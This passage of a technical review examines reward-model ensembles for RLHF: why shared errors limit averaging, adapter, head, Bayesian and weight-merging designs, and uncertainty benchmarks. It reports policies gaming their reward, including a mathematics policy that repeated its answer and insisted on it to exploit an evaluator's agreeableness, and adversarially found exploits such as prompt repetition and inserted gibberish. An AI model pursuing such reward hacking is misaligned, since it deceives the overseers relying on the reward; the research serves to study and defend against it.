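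To see why, they trained an oracle model on all the human labels and used it to label data for new ensembles. Since they knew the oracle's exact probabilities, they could compute each ensemble's true error on every pair. The rank correlation between this error and the members' disagreement was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42, so disagreement accounted for at most 13% of the variation in error (0.36 squared). The average prediction was nonetheless well calibrated, so it showed roughly how often the ensemble would be wrong, but disagreement was a poor guide to which pairs it would get wrong.

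Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several. Eisenstein and colleagues in effect tested this. Separate pretraining made the members more different and the ensembles better, so the suspicion was at least partly right. But five models pretrained from different seeds, with the same architecture and corpus, still shared the same kinds of errors.

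### The averaging theorem and its premise

Monteiro Paes and colleagues nevertheless prove that, as n grows, the expected gold reward of a policy that is optimal for the average of n reward models approaches that of the policy that is optimal for the gold reward itself. The gap shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many members.

The proof has two steps. For a fixed KL penalty β, the first bounds the loss of gold reward by

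C · (standard deviation of the gold reward) · (root-mean-square error of the reward model),

with both quantities measured over responses from the starting policy. The second step computes the error of the average. Let s be the root-mean-square error of one member. Squaring the average error gives n terms for individual members and n(n − 1) products of the errors of two different members. If errors are independent and average zero, the products vanish in expectation, which leaves s²/n. Taking the square root gives s/√n.

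The constant C makes the bound very loose. When rewards lie between −B and B, the proof gives C = e^(2B/β)/β. For B = 2, this is about 55 at β = 1 and 2 × 10¹⁸ at β = 0.1. The theorem therefore describes how the gap shrinks with n but gives almost no information about the gap's size.

The more serious problem is the premise that members are right on average. For every response, the mean score over all possible training runs must equal the gold reward. New seeds produce new runs, but they don't change the preference data, the architecture or usually the backbone. If all possible runs overrate lists by an average of one point, averaging a million of them still leaves an error of one point. Writing b for the root-mean-square size of this common error and s now for the individual part, the error of the average becomes

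√( b² + s²/n ),

which approaches b instead of zero. The same proof then shows that the policy approaches the optimum for the average reward model that this training process produces.

Both biased labels and gaps in the data can cause shared errors. If labelers never compared a refusal with a helpful answer, adding more members trained on their labels cannot supply the missing comparison. Monteiro Paes and colleagues state the assumption explicitly and leave systematic bias to future work. Given the lists and the doubled summaries, the theorem is best read as applying to errors due to the random seed.

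### A ceiling on what averaging can achieve

How much a shared error costs is easy to calculate if everything is normally distributed. Let the gold reward have a variance of 1. Each member's score is the gold reward plus a shared error with variance 0.5 and an individual error with variance 0.5, all independent. Averaging k members divides only the individual part by k, so the correlation between the average score and the gold reward is

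1 / √( 1 + 0.5 + 0.5/k ).

The table compares this with members that are equally accurate on their own but share no error. It also gives the average gold reward of the best of 1,000 responses. This average is the correlation times 3.24, the expected maximum of 1,000 standard normal draws.

| Members | Correlation, half the error shared | Best of 1,000 | Correlation, no error shared | Best of 1,000 |
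|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 2.29 | 0.71 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 2.56 | 0.91 | 2.96 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 2.62 | 0.98 | 3.16 |
| No limit | 0.82 | 2.65 | 1.00 | 3.24 |

When ensemble members share half their error, averaging five of them gives three quarters of the error reduction that averaging can achieve. Five members with independent errors do better than any number of members that share half their error.

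Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the same idea as an effective number of members. If the errors of any two members have correlation ρ, then k members reduce error as much as

k / ( 1 + (k − 1)ρ )

independent ones. In this example ρ is 0.5, so five members are worth 1.67 and no ensemble is worth more than 2.

The numbers in the example are invented but close to the T5 measurements. In the example, the scores of two members have a correlation of 0.75. If scores are normal with equal spread, this correlation equals the share of the best-of-n gain that holds up under other models' scores. That share was 0.76 for models from different pretraining runs and 0.89 for models from the same run, so models from the same run have much less individual error to remove. With these correlations and the same single-model accuracy, a finetune ensemble of five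 should gain about 40% as much as a pretrain ensemble. The measured gains on summaries were 2.0 points for the finetune ensemble and 4.7 points for the pretrain ensemble, a ratio of 43%.

However, agreement between scores cannot separate the shared error from the gold reward. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a substitution. Adding any quantity to the gold reward of each response and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. If five members give an answer 3 points, its gold reward may be 3, or it may be 1 with a shared error of 2. Telling these cases apart requires information from outside the ensemble.

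Disagreement between members doesn't help in this model either. With normal errors, the spread of the members' scores is independent of their mean, the shared error and the gold reward, so penalising it only adds noise. Real reward models behave similarly on ordinary text. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward models that differed only in their random seed. Their disagreement had a correlation of −0.05 with the gold reward on ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses designed to make them disagree. This is consistent with the observation that a variance penalty helps mainly in reinforcement learning, where the policy can produce such responses.

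In this calculation, as in any with independent normal noise, the reward levels off but does not fall. The falling rewards in the T5 experiments require an error that grows as the policy moves away, like the one in the length example. A real ensemble with a large shared error can therefore do worse than this table suggests.

### Why another study was more optimistic

Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles are highly effective against over-optimisation, even though they used finetune ensembles, which were the weaker kind in the T5 experiments.

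The labels probably explain most of the difference. The same gold model labeled the training pairs and graded the final policy. If it scored lists too highly, ensemble members that learned to do the same would be correct by definition. With human labels, an independent judge can count the same bias as an error.

The T5 evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models it was checking, and its scores also showed less hacking than PaLM 2's. In Coste and colleagues' setup, the evaluator produced all the labels, so its scores could not reveal mistakes in them.

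Training length may also have mattered. Eisenstein and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for 20,000 steps on the two tasks with human comparisons, while most of Coste and colleagues' runs lasted 3,000 steps. Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that when reward and KL divergence are measured during a run, the policy may not yet have found the highest reward available at that divergence. However, steps are not strictly comparable between the two studies, and the one run that Coste and colleagues extended stayed stable.

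The measurements conflict less than the conclusions. Without a KL penalty, the cautious ensembles of Coste and colleagues over-optimised under PPO too. In the T5 experiments, the main evaluator's reward fell under a pretrain ensemble only with the smallest members. Neither result includes human ratings of the trained policies, which would be the best way to determine how much harm the remaining errors do.

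### Attempts to make members differ

The least resource-intensive way to vary members is to give them different data. Gleave and Irving had each member ignore a random half of the comparisons and count the other half twice. Members' disagreement then tracked error slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Coste and colleagues gave every member all the data because training on less of it makes each one worse. Random subsets also come from the same labelers with the same habits, so they can't be expected to remove a bias that runs through the whole dataset.

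Using different model families changes more. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school mathematics without showing it the answers. The reward was the log-probability that an evaluator answered "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. With the policy acting as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued for much longer, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The policy had begun to repeat its final answer and insist that it was the only logical conclusion. This seems to have exploited the evaluator's tendency to agree.

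They then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. This failure is striking because a single very low probability pulls the average down sharply. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives 0.01, the average is −1.23, which is lower than the −0.69 from four evaluators at 0.5. The policy must therefore have found text that most of the evaluators scored highly and none scored very low.

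The evaluators in this experiment were small general models with no preference training, and one of them was the policy, which changed during the run, so the experiment is not a fair test of well-trained reward models from different families. But it does show that models from different developers, pretrained separately, can still share weaknesses. Many reward models also share preference data or start from the same earlier reward model, which makes them less independent than you would expect from their names.

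In Adv-RM, Bukharin and colleagues train an adversarial policy to write responses that one reward model scores highly and a second scores very low. The adversary's reward is the first model's score minus a multiple of the second's, and the reward counts only if the first model scores the response above its average for ordinary responses. They then add about 1,000 of these responses to the preference data, each as the rejected answer in a pair with an ordinary response, and retrain the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

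The attacks exposed weaknesses in leading reward models of the time. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt. Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the 340-billion-parameter one rewarded missing punctuation. Human judges confirmed that the attack had succeeded in 100% of cases for the Skywork model, 83% for the smaller Nemotron model and 79% for the larger one.

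These attacks transferred only weakly from the Skywork model to others, and not at all between the Nemotron models. This is limited evidence in favor of mixed ensembles, because the method selects for attacks that don't transfer. The adversary was rewarded for finding text that a second model scored low, which steered it away from any error the two models shared. The result shows that large reward models have many individual weaknesses but leaves open how many they share.

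In tests with 8-billion-parameter models and human preference data, retraining on the attacks let the policy keep improving for two to three times as many steps as with a standard reward model. Training was more stable than with ensembles combined by the mean or by the mean minus the standard deviation. In a separate test with a gold model, the highest reward was only slightly better, so the main benefit was that reward declined later and less. The procedure takes about three times the computation of standard training. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss responses that all the reward models overrate.

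*RewardUQ* compared uncertainty-aware reward models and found that model size and initialisation affected their performance most. This fits the T5 results, where using a larger model or a different pretraining run made more difference than using another fine-tuning seed.

In the mathematics experiment, giving the evaluator correct answers to a small share of the problems helped more than adding evaluators. Rentschler and Roberts returned to a single evaluator and included the correct answer in its instructions for 10% of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable through the long run. With answers for only 1%, accuracy declined slightly but did not collapse. They think the known answers kept the evaluator's standard of correctness from drifting, although they did not test this separately. Many tasks have no answer key, but a developer can often get trusted judgements for a small sample.

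Such a sample can also measure the shared error if it is accurate. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in the outside judgement is indistinguishable from an error shared by all members. If the true shared variance is 0.5 and the outside judge adds noise with variance 0.3, the estimate is 0.8. They therefore use two outside judgements, subtract each from the members' scores, and compute the covariance between the two sets of differences. If the errors of the two judgements are independent of each other and of the members' errors, the noise drops out of the estimate. They recommend judgements from different kinds of source, such as a program that checks answers and a judge from outside the ensemble, because two closely related language models may well make the same mistakes.

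## Cheaper ensembles and the quality of their uncertainty estimates

Five separate reward models need five times the memory and computation of one. With an 8-billion-parameter backbone and two bytes per weight, each model takes up 16 gigabytes, so five take up 80. Scoring takes about two operations per weight for every token, or 8 trillion operations for one model to score a 500-token text and 40 trillion for all five. Training the members one after another takes five times the computation but no extra memory. In *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026), measured times grew nearly in proportion to the number of models. An ensemble of four 1.1-billion-parameter reward models took four times as long to train as a single one and 4.04 times as long to score a batch of responses.

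Ensembles need fewer resources when their members share most of the network. The table estimates the resources needed for five members with a Llama 3.1 8B backbone, whose hidden states have 4,096 values. It also includes a Bayesian linear head, which replaces the members with a range of plausible heads.

| Design | Memory for weights | Backbone passes per response | Where members can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
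| Five full reward models | 80 GB | 5 | Every weight |
| Five LoRA adapters of rank 16 | 16.4 GB | 5 | A small change to every layer, and the head |
| Five linear heads | 16 GB | 1 | Only the head |
| One Bayesian linear head | 16.1 GB | 1 | Only the head |
| Five models merged into one | 16 GB | 1 | Nowhere, once merged |

Five linear heads have 20,485 weights in total. A LoRA adapter on every weight matrix has about 42 million, or 0.5% as many as the backbone. Adapters save memory but little computation at scoring time, because a change in the first layer alters every hidden state above it, so each ensemble member needs its own full pass. If only the top quarter of the layers had adapters, the members could share the computation for the lower layers, and five members would take as much computation as two full passes.

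### Several heads on one backbone

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, put three linear heads on one backbone, trained everything together and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. They compared this model with a single reward model and with three separate ones. The policy and the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model 6.7 billion, all from Meta's OPT family. During long PPO training, the gold reward rose and then fell with the single model. The three-headed model did better than the single one and reached a gold reward similar to that of the three separate models. It also needed only one pass over the preference data, while each separate model was trained for three.

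For a given response, the scores of two heads differ by (w₁ − w₂)·h, where h is the shared hidden state. If the backbone computes the same hidden state for an exploit and a good answer, each head scores the two equally, so no combination of the scores can distinguish them.

Freezing the backbone makes the heads even more alike. The loss of a linear head on fixed hidden states is convex, so training pulls every head towards the same solution, whatever its random starting weights. Each training step changes w only along the difference between two hidden states in the data, so the heads keep their random starting values, and therefore disagree, in directions the data never cover. That disagreement is desirable, but tens of thousands of pairs cover almost all 4,096 directions at least slightly, and long training would remove most of it. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty that holds each head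 near its own random start. It also uses small multilayer perceptrons as heads, which makes the loss non-convex.

Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that disagreement within an ensemble built on one pretrained model predicted error poorly. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that this result was specific to summaries and that heads on a shared backbone work better for open-ended instructions. Their evidence covers calibration and gold reward, so it doesn't show whether the heads disagree most on the responses they get wrong. They also suggest that more than three heads may add more noise than useful variety.

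### LoRA adapters and how to keep them different

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, gave each ensemble member its own adapter and linear head. Adapters alone did not work well on a chat model that had never learned to predict rewards, so the researchers first trained the whole backbone with shared heads on one preference dataset and then trained the adapters on a second, human-labeled one.

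One study compared three-member ensembles built from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. In best-of-n with up to 200 samples, the LoRA ensemble did as well as three separate reward models and better than three linear heads, and every ensemble beat a single model. Three separate models did not fit in memory for PPO, where the LoRA ensemble did best. Its lead over linear heads on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, was small (4.35 ± 0.12 against 4.20 ± 0.10) and could be due to chance. Only the LoRA ensemble was trained on the two datasets in separate stages, which may also have helped.

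LoRA members start out nearly identical. An adapter adds the product BA to a weight matrix, and B starts at zero, so at first every member computes the same function apart from its head. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that five plain LoRA members were too alike to give useful warnings of over-optimisation. Their disagreement rose quickly up to a KL divergence of about 50, where gold rewards were still high, so it did little to distinguish responses in that range from the over-optimised ones between 50 and 100.

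They made the members differ by stacking the A matrices of all members and rewarding a high value of

nuclear norm / Frobenius norm.

The nuclear norm is the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. If two members' A matrices are identical single rows of length 1, the singular values are 1.41 and 0, and the ratio of the nuclear norm to the Frobenius norm is 1. If the rows are perpendicular instead, both singular values are 1, and the ratio is 1.41. With this term, disagreement rose gradually as the policy moved away from its starting point.

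However, different A matrices do not guarantee different judgements. This method also applies the preference loss to the members' average score, so each member need not fit the data by itself. Two members can disagree about a familiar response as long as their errors cancel, in which case their disagreement does not indicate a lack of data.

With Llama 2 7B, a single fully trained reward model was right on 68.5% of pairs, the plain LoRA ensemble on 71.0% and the diverse one on 72.0%. With a 330-million-parameter model, the figures were 69.4%, 69.7% and 69.7%. Zhai and colleagues also report a lower expected calibration error, which is computed by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy. Their values, 0.48 to 0.52, look too high to be ordinary calibration errors. A model that is right 70% of the time would have an error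 of 0.2 if its confidence were always 50%, and 0.3 if it were always 100%. They appear to have grouped pairs by how much higher the preferred response scored than the rejected one. That puts right and wrong predictions in separate groups, so the small improvements are weak evidence of better calibration.

The results under optimisation are more useful. A policy trained to maximise the diverse ensemble's mean score on Reddit summaries still over-optimised. Subtracting a multiple of the members' standard deviation from the mean prevented this in runs with four random seeds. The subtraction also lowered the proxy reward, presumably because the policy avoided some good unfamiliar responses as well as bad ones. The full method beat ordinary training on both summaries and helpful replies, where the policy had 7 billion parameters. But ordinary training used a single reward model and a different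 form of KL penalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adapters.

### Dropout at scoring time

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of a network's values to zero. If it stays on during scoring, the same network gives a slightly different score each time, and the spread of these scores can serve as an uncertainty estimate. For implicit reward models, *RewardUQ* tests a version that places dropout just before the output layer and scores each response under 20 random masks.

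The members here share all their weights and differ only in which values they ignore. For a linear score head, the spread has a simple formula. With dropout rate p and the usual rescaling of the remaining values, the standard deviation of the score is

√( p/(1 − p) · Σ (wᵢhᵢ)² ).

At a dropout rate of p = 0.05, a score of 1 that comes from a single value in the hidden state has a standard deviation of 0.23. If 100 values contribute 0.01 each, the standard deviation is 0.023. The spread therefore measures how much the score depends on a few values. The number of training comparisons does not enter the formula, so a score can look certain even if the reward model was never trained on anything like the response.

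Dropout in an implicit reward model also takes more computation than it seems to. The model computes the hidden states only once, but each mask requires a new pass through the output layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, that layer has about 525 million weights, so 20 masks require about 10.5 billion multiplications per token, more than one pass through the whole model.

### A Bayesian linear head

A Bayesian head makes the link between data and uncertainty explicit. Instead of training several heads, the developer fits one linear head on a frozen backbone and works out which other weights would fit the comparisons almost as well. The Laplace approximation describes these weights with a normal distribution centred on the fitted head. Its covariance is H⁻¹, where H measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from the optimum:

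H = Σ p(1 − p) · (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI.

The sum runs over the training pairs, z⁺ and z⁻ are the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses, and p is the predicted probability of the observed choice. The constant λ says how strongly the developer expects small weights before seeing any data. The uncertainty of a response with hidden state z is then

√( zᵀ H⁻¹ z ).

*RewardUQ* leaves out the factor p(1 − p). That factor depends on the current weights, so keeping it would mean recalculating the whole sum whenever new labels changed the weights.

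Suppose hidden states have two values, λ is 1, and the two responses in each of 100 training pairs differ only in the first value, by 1. Without the factor p(1 − p), H has 101 and 1 on its diagonal. The uncertainty is 0.10 for a response with z = (1, 0) and 1 for a response with z = (0, 1). Another 300 pairs of the same kind would halve the first uncertainty and leave the second unchanged.

The same example shows a problem with estimating uncertainty for single responses. Let response A have z = (1, 1) and B have z = (0, 1). Each has an uncertainty of about 1, because the data contain no information about the second value. That value is the same in both responses, so it cancels when they are compared, and the uncertainty of their difference, calculated from z_A − z_B = (1, 0), is only 0.10. Separate intervals for A and B can therefore overlap widely even when there is little uncertainty about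 which is better. The cause is again the arbitrary zero point of the Bradley-Terry model, which centring addresses in ordinary ensembles.

A Bayesian linear head also treats the hidden states as given, so its uncertainty estimate for a proof's score can be very low even if the backbone has not encoded whether the proof is valid.

In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) apply the same approximation to LoRA weights, which extends the uncertainty to the layers inside the backbone. The gradient of the score with respect to the adapter weights replaces z. They trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model and used it to choose among up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. With the plain score, the gold reward eventually fell as the number of responses grew. Subtracting a multiple of the variance or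 the standard deviation from the score gave considerably better results, and the two penalties performed similarly. They did not test the method in reinforcement learning.

They also average several such models, assuming that the members' errors are independent. For n members, the variance of the average is the sum of their variances divided by n², so the average of five equally uncertain members has a standard deviation 2.24 times smaller than a single member's. This formula does not include the differences between the members' fitted scores. If one member gives a response 1 and another gives it 8, the combined uncertainty is the same as if both gave it 4.5.

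*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) presents a reward model that treats the reward as uncertain. The model updates its estimate from a few demonstrations in the prompt, so a user can steer it without retraining.

### Merging the members into one network

A developer can also combine the members into one reward model by averaging their weights instead of their scores, as with the four reward models behind Compass-V2. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) introduced this for reward models. Its members all derive from the same pretrained model, though some start from different checkpoints of the same fine-tuning run. The method trains the score head first, so that its random weights don't distort the backbone, and then trains the members with different data orders, learning rates and dropout rates.

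For linear heads on a frozen backbone, averaging weights is exactly the same as averaging scores. In a deep network the two differ, but not by much if the members are close together. If δ is the difference between two members' weight vectors, the average of their scores exceeds the merged model's score by about

⅛ · δᵀ C δ,

where C is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the weights. Halving the distance between the members reduces this gap to a quarter.

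Members trained from scratch usually have weights that are too far apart to average. One network might detect politeness with its first unit and correctness with its second, while another does the reverse. Both networks work, but averaging their weights gives two units that each detect a mix of the two qualities. Starting from the same pretrained model keeps the units in corresponding roles, and fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way. A developer therefore can't merge a Llama-based reward model with a Qwen-based one, or merge members from the separate pretraining runs that made T5 ensembles more effective.

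The remaining difference between averaging weights and averaging scores may be an advantage of averaging weights. Ramé and colleagues analyse a simplified network in which a feature affects the score only if the backbone extracts it and the head uses it. If a share p of the members have learned a feature, averaging scores gives it a weight of p. Averaging weights gives it a weight of p², because extraction and use are each scaled by p and then multiplied. A feature that only one of five members learned therefore has a weight of 0.2 in the averaged scores and 0.04 in the merged model. Features that a single member picked up by memorising wrong labels mostly disappear from the merged model.

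Their experiments are consistent with this. When they flipped a quarter of the training labels, the merged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than averaged scores did and was slightly more accurate on summaries from other policies.

But a bias that every member has learned keeps its full weight, since 1² is 1. By the formula, merging can even make such a bias relatively stronger. If all the members reward length and only one in five has learned to check facts, length outweighs fact-checking by 5 to 1 when scores are averaged and by 25 to 1 after merging. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that merging would probably preserve a shared preference for length.

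"WARM: On the Benefits of Weight Averaged Reward Models" tested merging on Reddit summaries, with preference labels from a large PaLM model instead of people. A policy trained with six merged reward models beat one trained with the best single model in 79.4% of comparisons. The same PaLM model judged these comparisons, so they would not reveal errors in its preferences. A separate, larger reward model also gave higher scores to policies trained with merged models, but those scores still fell late in training. Merging ten models delayed the fall without raising the peak. Merging two models worked better than averaging their scores, but the paper did not test larger score ensembles because of the computation required.

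A merged model gives a single score for each response, with no other members' scores to compare it with, so it provides no uncertainty estimate. It therefore can't be used to penalise responses whose reward is uncertain or to help choose which pairs to label.

### Splitting a layer into experts and merging it back

*UMM-RM* creates variety inside a single network. It copies each feedforward layer it modifies into eight identical experts. One shared expert processes every token, and a router picks two, four or six of the other seven. The experts diverge during preference training because the router sends them different tokens. In most experiments, the shared expert contributes 75% of the layer's output and the chosen experts contribute the rest.

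After training, Fu and Xue merge the experts into one ordinary layer. The shared expert keeps its 75%, and the other seven divide the remaining 25% according to weights learned from 1,000 preference pairs. With equal weights, each would contribute less than 4%. The merged model scores a batch as fast as a standard reward model but takes twice as long to train.

They trained policies with PPO on reward models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and used a 13-billion-parameter gold model. With a standard 1.1-billion-parameter reward model, the gold reward rose early and then collapsed. With *UMM-RM* it peaked higher and declined less. With four or six chosen experts, it was also generally higher than with an ensemble of four separate models or a *WARM* merger of three. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, compared the trained policies' answers. These are the percentages for *UMM-RM* with six chosen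 experts:

| Opponent | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before PPO | 36.4 | 34.3 | 29.3 |
| Single reward model | 36.4 | 42.3 | 21.3 |
| Ensemble of four, mean | 22.0 | 60.4 | 17.6 |
| Ensemble of four, minimum | 28.3 | 60.2 | 11.5 |
| Ensemble of four, variance penalty | 23.9 | 62.4 | 13.7 |

The lead over the mean of four models is small, and the version with four chosen experts did worse than that mean, with 11.8% wins and 17.1% losses. The lead over the policy before PPO is only 7 points, so none of these reward models improved the answers much.

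The accuracy results have a weak baseline. The standard 1.1-billion-parameter model got 44.6% of pairs right on Anthropic's helpfulness data, worse than guessing, while *UMM-RM* reached 57.6%. An ensemble averaging four standard models reached 55.0%, which would be surprising if every member were worse than chance. Something other than a lack of variety probably went wrong in training the single model.

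It is also unclear how much the merging step contributes. With six chosen experts, the unmerged model's gold reward generally kept rising, while the merged model's peaked higher and then fell. The shared expert's weight had a large effect. The policy over-optimised at a weight of 10%, and the final gold reward was lowest at 90%. The experiments did not include a standard model trained for twice as long, which would have matched the training time.

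### How RewardUQ compared the methods

Most of these studies tested one method in one setting and used their own measures. *RewardUQ*, from ETH Zurich, ran the same tests on four methods: 20 small multilayer-perceptron heads on a frozen backbone, eight LoRA adapters, dropout with 20 masks, and a Bayesian linear head.

The team built each method on two families of starting models, the general Qwen3 series (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) and the Skywork reward models built on Qwen3 (0.6 to 8 billion). They ran the LoRA and dropout methods only up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they require. The team trained on UltraFeedback (62,000 pairs), Skywork's smaller dataset (77,000) and the Tulu 3 dataset (273,000), and tested everything on the original RewardBench.

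Each method gives a response an interval of scores. If the intervals of two responses do not overlap, the prediction counts as confident. Every test pair then falls into one of four groups: confident and right, confident and wrong, unsure and right, or unsure and wrong. To rank the methods, *RewardUQ* combines these into

score = CR / ( a + 0.2·(1 − a) ) − CW / ( (1 − a) + 0.2·a ),

where a is ordinary accuracy, CR is the share of all pairs that are confident and right, and CW the share that are confident and wrong.

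Suppose a model is right on 80% of pairs and is confident on half of those and on a fifth of its errors. Its CR is then 0.40 and its CW is 0.04, so its score is 0.40/0.84 − 0.04/0.36 = 0.37. When it is confident, it is right 91% of the time. A model with the same accuracy that is always confident would have a CR of 0.80, a CW of 0.20 and a score of 0.40. The ranking can therefore put a model that is always confident above one with informative intervals, so a high rank alone does not show that the uncertainty is useful. The team acknowledges that any single score involves trade-offs like this.

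One measure of calibration is the expected calibration error of the predicted probabilities. The other uses the intervals' bounds on each probability and counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside them. If a method's upper bounds average 80% in one group of pairs and the response wins 85% of the time, the error for that group is 0.05. If the response won 75% of the time, the error would be zero. Bounds of 0% and 100% would never be wrong, so this measure makes sense only alongside the share of confident predictions.

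No method was best in every setting. The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings but scored lower than the multilayer-perceptron heads on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that freeze the backbone gained the most from starting with a Skywork reward model. When they started with a general Qwen3 model, they did worse than LoRA and dropout, which also train the layers below the head. This agrees with the finding by Zhang, Chen and colleagues that their adapters needed a backbone already trained to predict rewards.

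Starting from the Skywork backbones gives an advantage, but they had already learned from 26 million preference pairs, far more than any of the methods went on to use. The comparison therefore varies the amount of preference data as well as the starting point. Starting from Skywork is still good practical advice, since the models are free to download.

Larger models had better ranking scores, with diminishing returns. Accuracy generally rose or levelled off with size, but confident errors fell more slowly than confident correct answers rose. The smallest models gave many probabilities near 50%, and their probabilities further from 50% were slightly overconfident.

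Calibration differed little between methods. The expected calibration error was mostly below 0.10, and the error of the bounds was mostly below 0.04. The clearest exception was the set of multilayer-perceptron heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whose bounds became much less reliable.

The team chose not to train policies so that it could judge the uncertainty estimates without the noise of reinforcement learning. This makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out the text that matters most for over-optimisation. RewardBench contains ordinary responses, and a method can be well calibrated on those but still give narrow intervals to the responses a policy learns to produce to exploit the reward model. For a frozen backbone, the best available choice is probably a reward-trained starting model with a Bayesian head or several small heads, followed by a short policy run to check whether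 the uncertainty rises when the gold reward falls.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Uncertainty estimates can also reduce labeling costs. A developer generates many candidate pairs and has people label the ones from which the reward model would learn the most, instead of a random selection.

With a Bayesian head this is easy to calculate. Let d be the difference between the hidden states of two responses, and v = dᵀH⁻¹d the variance of their predicted difference in reward. In the version without the factor p(1 − p), labeling the pair lowers this variance to

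v / (1 + v).

Labeling a pair reduces a variance of 1 to 0.5, but a variance of 0.01 only to 0.0099. The label also reduces the uncertainty of other pairs whose hidden states differ in a similar direction, so one label can be informative about many responses.

A simpler rule is to pick pairs with predicted probabilities near 50%, but this doesn't distinguish close calls from pairs the model knows too little about. Two almost identical answers will always have a predicted probability near 50%, and labeling them teaches the model hardly anything because d is close to zero. Pairs on which people are evenly divided are also near 50%, however many labels the developer already has.

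In Gleave and Irving's experiment on summaries, using disagreement among similar ensemble members to choose which comparisons to label worked no better than choosing at random. Better uncertainty estimates might help, but *RewardUQ* did not run a labeling experiment. A developer who tries this method also needs to label a random batch of the same size to tell whether it saves any labels.
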